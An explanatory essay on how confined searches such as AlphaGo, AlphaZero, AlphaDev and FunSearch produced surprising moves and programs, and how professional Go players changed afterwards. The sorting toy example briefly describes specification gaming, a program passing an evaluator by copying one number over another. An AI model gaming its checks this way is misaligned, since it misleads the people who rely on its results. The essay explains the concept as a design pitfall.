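# Surprising discoveries from search confined to narrow formal domains

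## What does it mean to confine a search, and why ask whether it can still surprise?

A formal domain is a setting whose designers have fixed the rules, allowed steps and scoring in advance, in a form a computer can apply. Board games are a familiar example. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On each turn the program could do little more than place one stone on a legal point. At move 37 of the second game it played a move so odd that professional commentators thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, that stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win, as DeepMind's co-founder recalled ten years later (Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*).

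DeepMind later built other systems that search formal domains. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. AlphaDev built short sorting programs from processor instructions. FunSearch used a language model, a neural network trained to produce text and code, to write small programs that solve problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. A search here is any procedure that proposes candidates and keeps the good ones. Confining it means limiting what it may propose, what counts as good, or what it can interact with while it runs.

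### A search small enough to follow

Suppose the task is to find the shortest list of processor instructions that puts two numbers in ascending order. The numbers sit in two registers (storage slots inside the processor), r1 and r2, and there is a spare register, s1. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, give a solution with four instructions:

1. Copy r2 into s1.
2. Compare r1 with r2 and record which is larger.
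3. If r1 was larger, copy r1 into r2.
4. If r1 was larger, copy s1 into r1.

If r1 starts with 2 and r2 with 1, the first instruction copies the 1 into the spare register, and the second compares r1 with r2. Because r1 is larger, the third copies the 2 into r2, leaving a 2 in both main registers, and the fourth copies the 1 from the spare register into r1. If the numbers start in the right order, the last two instructions do nothing.

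The *search space* is everything the search could in principle produce under its rules. With three registers and these kinds of instruction (plain copies, comparisons, and copies that depend on "larger" or "smaller"), there are 21 possible instructions, not counting comparisons that repeat another in reverse. There are therefore 21⁴, or 194,481, lists of four instructions, which a laptop can go through very quickly. But the shortest program for three numbers has 11 instructions, and the extra register raises the choices at each step to 42, so there are about 7 × 10¹⁷ lists of that length. For four numbers, where the shortest program has 20 instructions, there are about 8 × 10³⁶.

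The *representation* is the form in which candidates are written, and it determines what the search can express. With the instructions above, three are never enough to put two numbers in order. One must compare the numbers, two must change the main registers if the numbers are out of order, and a fourth must save a number that the first change would otherwise overwrite. Ordinary processors also have instructions that return the smaller or the larger of two numbers directly, and with those, three are enough. The first instruction saves the first number, the second puts the smaller number in the first register, and the third puts the larger in the second. A search over the first vocabulary can never find this program because that vocabulary cannot express it.

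The *generator* is the part of a search that proposes candidates. The crudest generator lists every program in turn. Ullrich and Hack's generator builds programs one instruction at a time and drops any that has irretrievably lost one of the numbers. A neural network or a language model can also serve as the generator. The choice of generator doesn't change the search space, but it greatly affects which parts of the space a search reaches before the computing budget runs out.

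The last part is the *evaluator*, the automatic test that scores a candidate or checks that it is correct. Here it runs each program on two inputs, (1, 2) and (2, 1). These two tests are enough for every pair of numbers because the instructions contain no constants and can only compare the inputs with each other; for *n* numbers, the test has to cover all *n*! orderings. Ullrich and Hack define a correct output as one that is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input. Without the second requirement, the shortest program to pass would have one instruction, which copies r2 over r1 and turns (2, 1) into (1, 1). Researchers call this specification gaming, which means scoring well on the evaluator without doing what its designer intended.

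### Four places where a bound can sit

The toy example contains two kinds of bound that people easily confuse, one on the representation and one on the steps allowed. They are easier to distinguish in chess. AlphaZero's output format, which bounds the representation, has room for 4,672 moves (64 squares to move from, times 73 ways of leaving each). Most of those moves are illegal in any given position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program bounds the steps by setting the probability of illegal moves to zero before it chooses.

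A bound in the evaluator, by contrast, lets the generator write nonsense but keeps it from counting. The last place to set a bound is the system's access to the outside world, meaning the machines, files, networks and people it can read from or act on while it runs. This bound is independent of the others. A search that builds programs only from instructions to copy and compare registers cannot produce one that deletes files, whatever computer it runs on. A language model that writes ordinary code can, so whether its code is safe to run depends on where it runs.

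| | Steps allowed | Representation | Evaluator | Access to the outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Tight: legal moves only | Tight: a fixed list of encodable moves | Result of the game under the rules | None needed; it plays both sides itself |
| AlphaDev | Tight: add one legal instruction per turn, for a limited number of turns | Tight: a subset of the instructions of x86 processors | Correct output on test inputs, plus program length or measured speed | Narrow: timings from real machines |
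| FunSearch | Partial: rewrite one function inside a fixed program | Loose: program text | A score computed by running the program, within time and memory limits | Narrow while running, but the language model had learned from a large body of human code |

AlphaDev's entry in the last column is easy to overlook. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that when program length stopped being a good guide to speed, AlphaDev's designers ran candidates on physical processors and fed the timings back into the search, using ten machines during training and 100 for the final measurements. The timings were only numbers, but they gave the search information about the real world that did not follow from written rules. FunSearch is the loosest of the three on representation. Its designers wrote most of each program and left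 the language model one function to fill in, where it could write anything. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) concedes that a fixed frame of this kind may exclude some programs, but reports that it improved results overall because the model no longer spent effort, or made mistakes, on the routine parts.

### How the three systems search

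Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, without being shown the right answer. The system acts and receives a number that rates the outcome, and training then adjusts the system to make highly rated actions more likely. In AlphaDev, each action adds an instruction to an unfinished program. The rating, called the reward, depends on how well that program handles the test inputs and on how long or slow it has become.

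In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself. AlphaZero began with random moves and scored each finished game −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusted its neural network to bring its forecasts closer to the actual outcomes and its first guesses at a move closer to the results of a longer search. For chess, this took 44 million games and nine hours. AlphaGo's designers had first trained it on 30 million moves from games by human experts, and only then had it play against itself (Google's *AlphaGo*).

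Tree search looks ahead through possible continuations, which branch like a tree because each move permits several replies and each reply several further moves. Go has far too many continuations to try them all. Its search space is more than a googol (10¹⁰⁰) times larger than that of chess, according to *AlphaGo* (2016), a post on Google's research blog. AlphaZero therefore explores only part of the tree. Before each training move it simulated 800 lines of play, favouring moves that its network rated highly and that it had so far tried little. This makes the search very selective. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a champion program of the older type. AlphaDev uses the same method, with instructions in place of moves and no opponent.

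Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of the better ones, scores the copies and discards the failures. In FunSearch, a language model writes the altered copies. It receives two of the better programs so far and writes a similar one. The model is already trained and does not change during the search, so all the progress is in the population. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model modestly, as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

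### Surprise, and who is watching

Here, "unplanned" means only that the designers of these systems chose the rules and the score but not the result. During the match in Seoul, the DeepMind researcher Thore Graepel told the audience that his team had programmed the machine but had "no idea what moves it will come up with" (quoted in the press report *DeepMind Wins Pivotal Second Game In Match With Go Grandmaster*).

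In one sense, a formal domain cannot hold anything new. The rules of the toy example determine which of the 194,481 programs sort two numbers, whether or not anyone has looked. So surprise must be a fact about observers. A result is surprising when informed people thought it unlikely beforehand. A reader who had gone through the complete list of programs would find nothing on it surprising, but nobody can go through the equivalent list for Go.

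After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. According to an exhibit quotation on Google Arts & Culture, the estimate came from AlphaGo's calculations, so the program chose a move that it rated as very unlike human play. The figure therefore measures the move's distance from human habit, and is not evidence about its merit or about machines. In the fourth game, which he won, Lee Sedol played move 78, to which Google gave the same odds.

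Even knowing a program fully does not always help an observer predict what it will find. FunSearch's best-known find is a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, larger than any earlier set of its kind. The team ran the same experiment 140 times, and only four runs found it. Someone who had read all the code would still have been right to expect any given run to miss it.

It therefore matters who is surprised. Go professionals study the game for a lifetime, so their astonishment is decent evidence that a move was foreign to human practice. A shortcut in a sorting program is harder to judge. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, liken AlphaDev's discoveries to move 37, because one skipped step "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". But they built the system, and specialists in processor instructions might have found the shortcut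 less surprising.

### Directed search, open-ended search and the argument about bounds

AlphaZero, AlphaDev and FunSearch use directed search, which optimises one stated objective, such as winning a game, sorting correctly in fewer or faster instructions, or raising a score. FunSearch deliberately keeps its population varied, but it does so to avoid getting stuck on the way to a higher score. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) uses the term "open-ended search" for a different kind of system, one meant to keep innovating as biological evolution has, with no fixed final goal. One of its examples is Tierra, a digital world from the early 1990s in which small programs copy themselves inside a shared memory. Its creator, Thomas Ray, started it with a single hand-written program. Evolution then produced parasites, and later hyperparasites, which live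 off other parasites.

Designers also steer the two kinds of search differently. In a directed search, the score nearly always directly measures what the designer wants. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the incentive in an open-ended search is closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was among the results. The researchers compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy.

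That indirectness is why people concerned with safety would like to put bounds on open-ended search. One objection is that a system that can only go where its designers allow will find only what they could have imagined, so the bounds destroy the creativity that was the reason for building it. Ecoffet and colleagues regard this tension between creativity and control as unresolved. Move 37 and the later discoveries came from strictly bounded searches, yet experts had not foreseen them, and one such case is enough to refute the claim that bounds always rule out surprise. But all of these searches had fixed objectives, so they do not show whether open-ended search can still produce surprises when it is bounded. Hassabis also sets a higher bar for true invention than move 37. AlphaGo found a new way to play an existing game, but he would require a system to invent a game as deep as Go.

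## What did AlphaZero find in Go and chess that people had not?

AlphaZero and related programs mostly found that some familiar moves are worth more than strong players believed, or work much earlier in the game. Players already knew most of the moves that made these programs famous. Chess players had long sacrificed pieces for lasting pressure and pushed pawns at the enemy king, and Go players had long invaded corners.

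AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 from random play, and AlphaZero soon applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well. AlphaGo may therefore be imitating people when it plays a human-looking move, while AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero rediscovered such moves without human examples. Although the method is general, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

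### How the search improves on the network

AlphaZero's network takes a position *s* and returns a probability for each possible move and a value *v*, between −1 and +1, that forecasts the result of the game. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built in: the rules, the grid shape of the board, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on the length of games. They gave the network no opening theory or piece values.

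The tree search then tests the network's first estimates. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one move after another until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to a running average for every move along the path. At each step on the way down, the program takes the move *a* with the highest score on this formula:

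Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

- Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through move *a*, from the point of view of the player who is choosing.
- P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave the move.
- N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves in that position.
- c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has tried little. AlphaZero lets it grow slowly as simulations accumulate.

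A made-up example shows how the search can come to prefer a move that the network rated as unlikely. Suppose a position has only two legal moves, a familiar one that the network puts at 98% and a strange one at 2%. Let c be 1, and let Q start at 0 for an untried move. The familiar move is slightly good, with Q steady at 0.1, and it gets the first 99 simulations. By then its score has fallen to 0.1 + 0.98 × √99 / 100, or 0.1975, while the strange move's score has risen to 0.02 × √99, or 0.1990, so the hundredth simulation goes to the strange move. If that simulation returns a value of 0.5 and later ones agree, the strange move gets all the remaining simulations and finishes with 701 out of 800.

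But if the hundredth simulation returns −0.5, the search never tries the strange move again, even if it was the best move on the board. The designers reduced this danger in training by adding random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search. In training games the program also picks its moves at random in proportion to their simulation counts, so it sometimes plays its second or third choice. In matches it normally plays the move with the most simulations, but against a version of Stockfish with a library of prepared openings, the designers added a little randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves to avoid duplicate games.

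The counts also become the training target. In the example, training would pull the network's probability for the strange move from 2% towards 88%. If π(a) is the share of simulations that went to move *a*, p(a) the network's original probability and z the final result of the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

together with a small penalty that keeps the network's internal weights from growing too large. The first term is smallest when the value forecast matches the result, and the second when the network's probabilities match the search's. The improved network guides the next search, which can then look further along lines that the old network would have neglected. Human opinion doesn't enter this loop anywhere.

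*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) shows AlphaZero's search on move 30 of a game against Stockfish, after 100 simulations and after each tenfold increase up to a million. The search considered pushing a pawn to c6 but eventually chose to push a pawn to d5.

### Go: known moves at unfamiliar moments

AlphaGo's move 37 was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Shoulder hits are common, but this one was on the fifth line from the edge, where players thought it gave the opponent too much secure territory underneath. AlphaGo's search used one network to forecast human moves and another to estimate who was winning. The first network put the odds of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, but a move with good enough prospects could outweigh a very low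 forecast.

AlphaGo Zero was not trained to predict human moves, so it had no such predictions to override. After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. DeepMind's 2017 paper in *Nature*, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, reports that AlphaGo Zero discovered several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals use, during training. It played them often for a while, but later moved away from some of them and preferred variations that professionals had not known.

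The rediscoveries suggest that human players had learned something true about the game, since AlphaGo Zero arrived at the same sequences without access to their work. Its later move away from those sequences is weaker evidence that they were bad. A program that rates one line slightly above another will soon play the first nearly all the time, so a small difference in value can make a sequence disappear from its games. AlphaGo Zero was also surprisingly late to master "ladders", zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, which human beginners learn early.

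The early 3-3 invasion is the clearest case of a known move played at a new time. Players often claim a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from each edge. The opponent can invade underneath it, on the 3-3 point, and usually survive. Serious players all knew this, but the usual advice was to wait, because an early invader gained a small corner and gave the other side a solid wall facing the rest of the board. Master, a stronger version of AlphaGo, invaded early in online games against professionals around New Year 2017, and professionals then took up the idea. The programs also changed the sequence that followed. The older version ended with an exchange of stones along the edge, which also repaired weaknesses in the opponent's wall. The programs often skipped that exchange and played elsewhere.

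### Chess: two matches against Stockfish

In chess, DeepMind compared AlphaZero with another program, Stockfish, because the best chess programs had been stronger than any human for years. It published the results of a first match in 2017 and of a much longer one in 2018.

| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
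| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions already analysed | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |

Critics immediately objected to the conditions of the first match. Stockfish is designed to spend extra time on some positions, but it had to play at a fixed minute per move. It also had only one gigabyte of memory, which was very little for 64 threads, and it was a year-old version playing without its usual library of prepared openings. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, made several of these points publicly and called the result not very meaningful.

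The second match addressed most of the complaints. Stockfish had tournament time and the settings it had used to win its 2016 championship. Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaZero against the newest development version of Stockfish, against a version with a strong opening library, and from a range of set openings. AlphaZero won all of these matches, and it beat Stockfish even with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. Its share of the points was smaller than in the first match, so the early conditions had probably inflated its score.

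The hardware still could not be equalised, because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's chips for neural networks, which Stockfish could not use. AlphaZero's training took nine hours, but it used 5,000 such chips to generate the practice games. Both points bear on how efficient AlphaZero was. They matter less to what it found, because whether a sacrifice is sound does not depend on the hardware used to find it.

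### A game in which the queen could not get out

In its most striking games, AlphaZero gave up pieces without winning them back soon. Chess players count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. Columns are lettered a to h and rows are numbered 1 to 8, with White starting on rows 1 and 2. In one game from the first match, AlphaZero played White against Stockfish.

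On move 7 AlphaZero pushed a pawn to d5, where Stockfish could take it, and by move 15 it was two pawns behind. On moves 18 and 19 it advanced a pawn on the edge of the board to h4 and then h5, where it attacked Stockfish's queen. The queen retreated to h7, beside its own king. Once the king had moved into the corner, the queen could move safely only to g8. The queen did not move again until AlphaZero exchanged queens on move 35.

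On move 21 AlphaZero put a bishop on g5, where a pawn could capture it. Stockfish instead pushed a different pawn, attacking AlphaZero's queen and knight at the same time. AlphaZero moved the queen, and between moves 24 and 26 it lost a rook and a knight for a knight and a pawn. It was then behind by a rook and a pawn, or six points on the usual scale of piece values.

A human player with that count would normally resign. But Stockfish's queenside rook and knight had not moved from a8 and b8, and its queen was stuck on h7. AlphaZero exchanged a bishop for Stockfish's active rook on move 29 and captured the other rook, still on a8, on move 33. That left AlphaZero slightly ahead, but it did not win until move 117. The sacrifices gave it about a dozen moves in which much of Stockfish's army could not join in.

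Another game began with the same pawn sacrifice. On move 19 AlphaZero left a knight on h6 for the opposing king to take and made a quiet rook move, then pushed the rook's pawn. It was now a knight and a pawn behind, and again it won. Silver and colleagues printed ten games from the first match, all chosen from AlphaZero's 28 wins. Most games in the match were draws, so the ten show what the program could do rather than how it usually played.

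The difference in style probably comes from how the two programs evaluated positions. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero faced added up weighted scores for features its programmers had defined, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero used a neural network trained on the results of its own games, so a knight had no fixed value. Silver and colleagues also argue that one large misjudgement deep in the tree can decide Stockfish's move, because its search assumes the best reply at every step. In their account, AlphaZero's individual errors tend to cancel out because it averages over many positions.

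### Which of the chess ideas were new?

All three features of these games had human precedents. The pawn sacrifice on move 7 and the knight move that followed form an opening named after the Soviet grandmaster Lev Polugaevsky, who used it to beat Viktor Korchnoi in 1980. Tigran Petrosian, world champion in the 1960s, was famous for giving up a rook for a knight or bishop to restrict his opponent. The Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen liked to push his rook's pawns. AlphaZero also rediscovered each of the 12 most popular human openings, playing each one often at some stage of its training.

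*Game Changer*, by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, sorts AlphaZero's chess under headings that any strong player would recognise, such as outposts, piece activity and the march of the rook's pawn. Its play seemed new in how much material it gave up for such advantages and how long it went without a return. This was useful to players because Petrosian's sacrifices could be put down to one champion's unusual taste, but AlphaZero, trained without his games, made similar sacrifices and beat the strongest conventional program with them.

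The Decoder's *alphazero learns human concepts* reports that Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said AlphaZero inspired his transformation as a player. That is good evidence that its games contained something an expert could use, but it doesn't show whether Carlsen learned new ideas or gained confidence in old ones.

### Human concepts inside the network

Two programs can play the same move for different reasons, so a program's games don't fully show how it chooses its moves. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) therefore examined the network's internal activity. Their main tool was a linear probe, which predicts a human concept from a weighted sum of the numbers in that activity. They fitted probes on a large set of positions for concepts such as whether a side has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) or how freely its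 pieces can move. If the prediction works better from the internal activity than from the raw board, the network has probably computed something close to the concept.

Researchers tested for many concepts at every stage of processing in the network and at many points in training, and could reliably recover many of them. Early in training, the network's value forecast depended mostly on material, as a beginner's judgement does. King safety and mobility became important only much later. A second training run followed a very similar course. AlphaZero's openings, however, did not develop in the order that human openings had.

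In chess, AlphaZero's internal representation of material followed a pattern much like that of the corner sequences in Go. It first came to resemble Stockfish's and later in training began to move away from it, according to *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, a Chess.com account of the study. AlphaZero appears to have learned the conventional piece values and then refined them.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe finds only a correlation, so the network may not use the concept that the probe detects. The predictions were also incomplete, so part of what AlphaZero had learned did not match their definitions. A more important limit here is that researchers can only probe for concepts that someone has already defined, so the method cannot find new ones.

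### Teaching grandmasters something new

Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that AlphaZero had learned and people had not. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and looked for candidate directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero's search selected from those it rejected.

Most such directions would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test whether the concept was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than patterns from human games did.

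Four grandmasters then worked through puzzles built from the surviving concepts. They first solved a set unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in a second set, and finally tried a third set that they had not seen. Each player had between 36 and 48 puzzles in all. The share of correct answers rose for every one of them:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
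| Second | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| Third | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, and the gain is large for players of this standard, but it amounts to only 11 more correct answers. No comparison group worked through the same number of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the gain may come from practice, or from learning what sort of move tends to solve this kind of puzzle.

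A chess blogger on Lichess raises a different doubt, that grandmasters may know the idea in a position and still reject the right move because they miss something several moves later. If so, AlphaZero is ahead in calculation, and the puzzles don't reveal a missing concept. In one of the blogger's examples, White moves a bishop to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3, where it could have gone in the first place. The detour appears to waste a move, but it leaves Black's pawn on h6 instead of h7. In one sharp line, this makes White better, whereas Black would be much better with the pawn on h7. Any grandmaster understands the idea of provoking a weakness, but it takes exact analysis to see that the weakness matters here.

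The blogger's point also applies to the games against Stockfish, where it is hard to distinguish an idea from a very precise judgement about when to use it. Schut and colleagues have the most direct evidence that AlphaZero contained chess knowledge its human students lacked, but their experiment cannot distinguish the two either.

### Did professionals get better at Go?

Records of professional Go games span many decades and provide far more data than four grandmasters can. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a superhuman open-source program that learns by self-play as AlphaZero did, to evaluate the moves.

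For each move, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move it rated best. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would have given a 55% chance and the human move gave 52%, the human move scores 97. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in earlier recorded games, and they counted a game as more novel the earlier that move came.

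The quality of players' moves had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, and then rose sharply. Players also began to make novel moves earlier in the game. Before superhuman programs, a novel move scored on average 0.61 points lower than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves scored about 0.60 points higher than before and novel moves about 1.11 points higher, which nearly closed the gap. These amounts are small for a single move, but they add up over the 30 moves each player makes in the part of the game that the researchers studied.

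Players may have improved partly by memorising the programs' moves, but memorisation is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, based on several tests by Shin and colleagues. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of those moves rose too. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21. Players even improved in their replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. When the researchers added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the historical record, so that copied sequences would no longer count as new, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

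The timing strongly suggests that the programs caused the change, though the study cannot prove it, and the researchers leave open whether novelty itself produced the better moves. The measure of move quality is also somewhat circular, because professionals train with KataGo and similar programs. A player who picked up a program's mistaken preferences would also score higher, and superhuman Go programs do have blind spots. The novelty score counts new sequences, which may not contain new ideas.

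### Better openings, and more of the same ones

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) draws a less positive conclusion from much the same history. The study covers nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and compares the first eight moves in each corner before and after February 2017, when Leela, the first strong Go program of the new kind, became public. The share of the later period's most popular corner sequence rose from roughly zero to 18.7%. The newly popular sequences also left the two players closer to equal, by a program's estimate.

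But the professionals settled on very few of them. The four most common sequences made up 8% to 13% of the total for 15 years, then reached 37% after 2017. The strongest players converged most. By 2021, ten sequences accounted for 66.8% of corner openings among the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% among the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players are better at understanding moves that a program recommends without explaining. Their study had no comparison group of professionals without such programs, but the change was abrupt and followed many years of stability.

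Novelty can rise while diversity falls. Shin and colleagues compared each game with all earlier games, while Choi and colleagues compared players within the same year. If players abandon their old openings and all adopt the same few replacements, their play will look innovative on the first measure and uniform on the second. The two studies also looked at different parts of the game. Choi and colleagues found that players now spend less time on the standard corner moves and more on the later stages, after their prepared moves run out.

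Recent reporting describes the same convergence. Professionals train every day with programs like KataGo and copy their suggestions, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, and many players and fans find the resulting openings repetitive. Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, told *MIT Technology Review* in February 2026 that he had learned Go as an art. *Article*, a thread on the forum TalkChess (towforce, 2026), quotes him as saying, "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

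Digital Watch also reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, matches the computer's choice more than 37% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the study by Shin and colleagues, about 40% of all professional moves matched KataGo's choice, and most of the decades it covered came before any such program existed. The two percentages may come from different stages of the game and different settings, so they don't show that Shin Jin-seo copies less than his predecessors. Strong players often choose the same move as a program because the move is good. The concentration of corner openings is much better evidence of copying.

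The American Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, sees more freedom in the new style. He says the larger lesson from the programs was when to leave a pattern, though people had expected simply to copy new ones. Because the whole board matters at once, a player can break off a standard sequence at any point and move elsewhere. Players used to treat many of these sequences as units to complete. If Morse is right, players look most alike in the first eight moves in a corner, and their later choices may be more varied than that measure suggests.

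Shin Jin-seo showed what copying can achieve when he beat KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026, with a two-stone handicap worth about 17 or 18 points. The time rules also helped him, since he had five hours a game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026, in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报). He lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5 (권, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 2026, in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo).

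In the second game, Shin Jin-seo chose one of the longest and most complicated corner sequences in Go, which used up a large part of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse says people still make mistakes in it after years of study. Shin played it perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's answers.

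## What did AlphaDev find in short sorting programs, and how new was it?

AlphaDev applied AlphaZero's method to programs of a few dozen instructions, which people can read line by line and compare with older code. This makes it easier to tell whether a program contains a new idea than whether a strong chess or Go move does, since the move may only reflect better calculation. AlphaDev's best-known discovery, which specialists had missed for years, is that a standard sorting program contains a copying instruction it doesn't need. But most of the speed that a widely used C++ library gained from AlphaDev's programs came from an idea people already had.

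### Sorting networks

Standard libraries sort a long list by dividing it into shorter ones and using special routines for the shortest. One long sort calls these routines many times, so small savings add up. For three, four and five items, the human programs AlphaDev had to beat were *sorting networks*, fixed series of comparators. A comparator compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order.

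One network for three numbers (A, B, C) compares B with C, then A with C, then A with B. It turns (3, 2, 1) into (3, 1, 2), then (2, 1, 3), then (1, 2, 3). It makes the same comparisons for every input, even when some are unnecessary.

This rigidity lets programmers avoid branches, the points where a processor must take one of two paths through the code. Processors predict which path to take and lose time when the prediction is wrong. A comparator needs no branch because the four-instruction program for two numbers uses only a copy to a spare register, a comparison and two conditional moves. Sorting three numbers takes three comparators, or 12 instructions, plus six more to load the numbers from memory and store them again, which gives the human benchmark of 18. Four items need five comparators and 28 instructions in total, and five items need nine comparators and 46 instructions.

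### AssemblyGame

AlphaDev searches for shorter programs by playing AssemblyGame, a single-player game in which each move appends one instruction. It wins by producing a correct, fast program, and its reward depends on correctness and on length or speed. The state of the game consists of the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on the test inputs.

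One wrong instruction can break an otherwise correct program, which makes the space of possible programs hard to search. AlphaDev's network predicts correctness and speed separately. Because the search could use the predicted speed, Mankowitz and colleagues had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

The designers also narrowed the choice of actions with six rules. Some excluded illegal instructions, such as comparing two memory locations or using an empty register. Others removed redundant, equivalent programs. For example, AlphaDev had to read memory locations and start using new registers in order, and it could not make two comparisons in a row, since the second result would overwrite the first. These rules helped learning converge faster.

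Another rule allowed AlphaDev to read and write each memory location only once, which excludes some programs that do not duplicate others. DeepMind apparently did not apply this rule in every run, because one of the 17-instruction programs in Mankowitz and colleagues' supplement loads the third number twice.

### The swap move

In the three-number network above, the first comparator guarantees that B ≤ C. The other two comparators then produce these outputs:

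- first position: min(A, B, C)
- second position: max(min(A, C), B)
- third position: max(A, C)

AlphaDev's "swap move" replaces min(A, B, C) with min(A, B). If B is no larger than C, then C can be left out when looking for the smallest number. If the guarantee is broken, the shortcut can fail:

| | (3, 1, 2) | (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Is B ≤ C? | Yes | No |
| min(A, B, C), the original first output | 1 | 1 |
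| min(A, B), the shortcut | 1 | 2 |
| max(min(A, C), B) | 2 | 2 |
| max(A, C) | 3 | 3 |
| Result with the shortcut | (1, 2, 3) | (2, 2, 3) |

If the shortcut receives (3, 2, 1), it loses the 1 and returns the 2 twice. This never happens in the full program, because the comparator for B and C runs first and turns (3, 2, 1) into (3, 1, 2).

The shortcut saves one copying instruction. After the program has compared A with C, one register holds the smaller of the two, which we can call *m*, and another still holds the original A. The last comparator has to put the smaller of *m* and B in the first position, and it would normally start by copying *m* to a spare register. The shorter program skips the copy and uses the register that holds A:

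- If B is the smaller, it overwrites that register, so the old contents don't matter.
- If *m* is smaller than B, it is also smaller than C. Then *m* must be A, which is already in the register.

In the blog post *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, Justine (2023), a C library author, prints the 18-instruction program and marks the line that can be removed without affecting whether it sorts correctly.

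The copy exists partly because x86 instructions overwrite one of their inputs. Justine points out that ARM processors can write the chosen number to a third register, so they don't need these copies. The ARM program in the post sorts three numbers with 13 instructions, including loads and stores.

### The copy move and a different way to sort four items

The "copy move" relies on the same kind of reasoning, inside a network for eight items. At one point the network computes max(B, min(A, C, D)), but earlier comparators ensure that D is at least min(A, C). D therefore cannot change the minimum, so AlphaDev leaves it out and saves an instruction.

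AlphaDev changed the structure of the program more in VarSort4, a routine for lists of up to four items. The human version checks the length of the list and then runs the sorting network for two, three or four items. If the list has more than two items, AlphaDev's version sorts the first three right away. If there is a fourth, a simplified routine then inserts it among the sorted three. Inserting one item into a sorted list is a very old method, but here it replaced a separate four-item network and cut the program from 66 instructions to 37.

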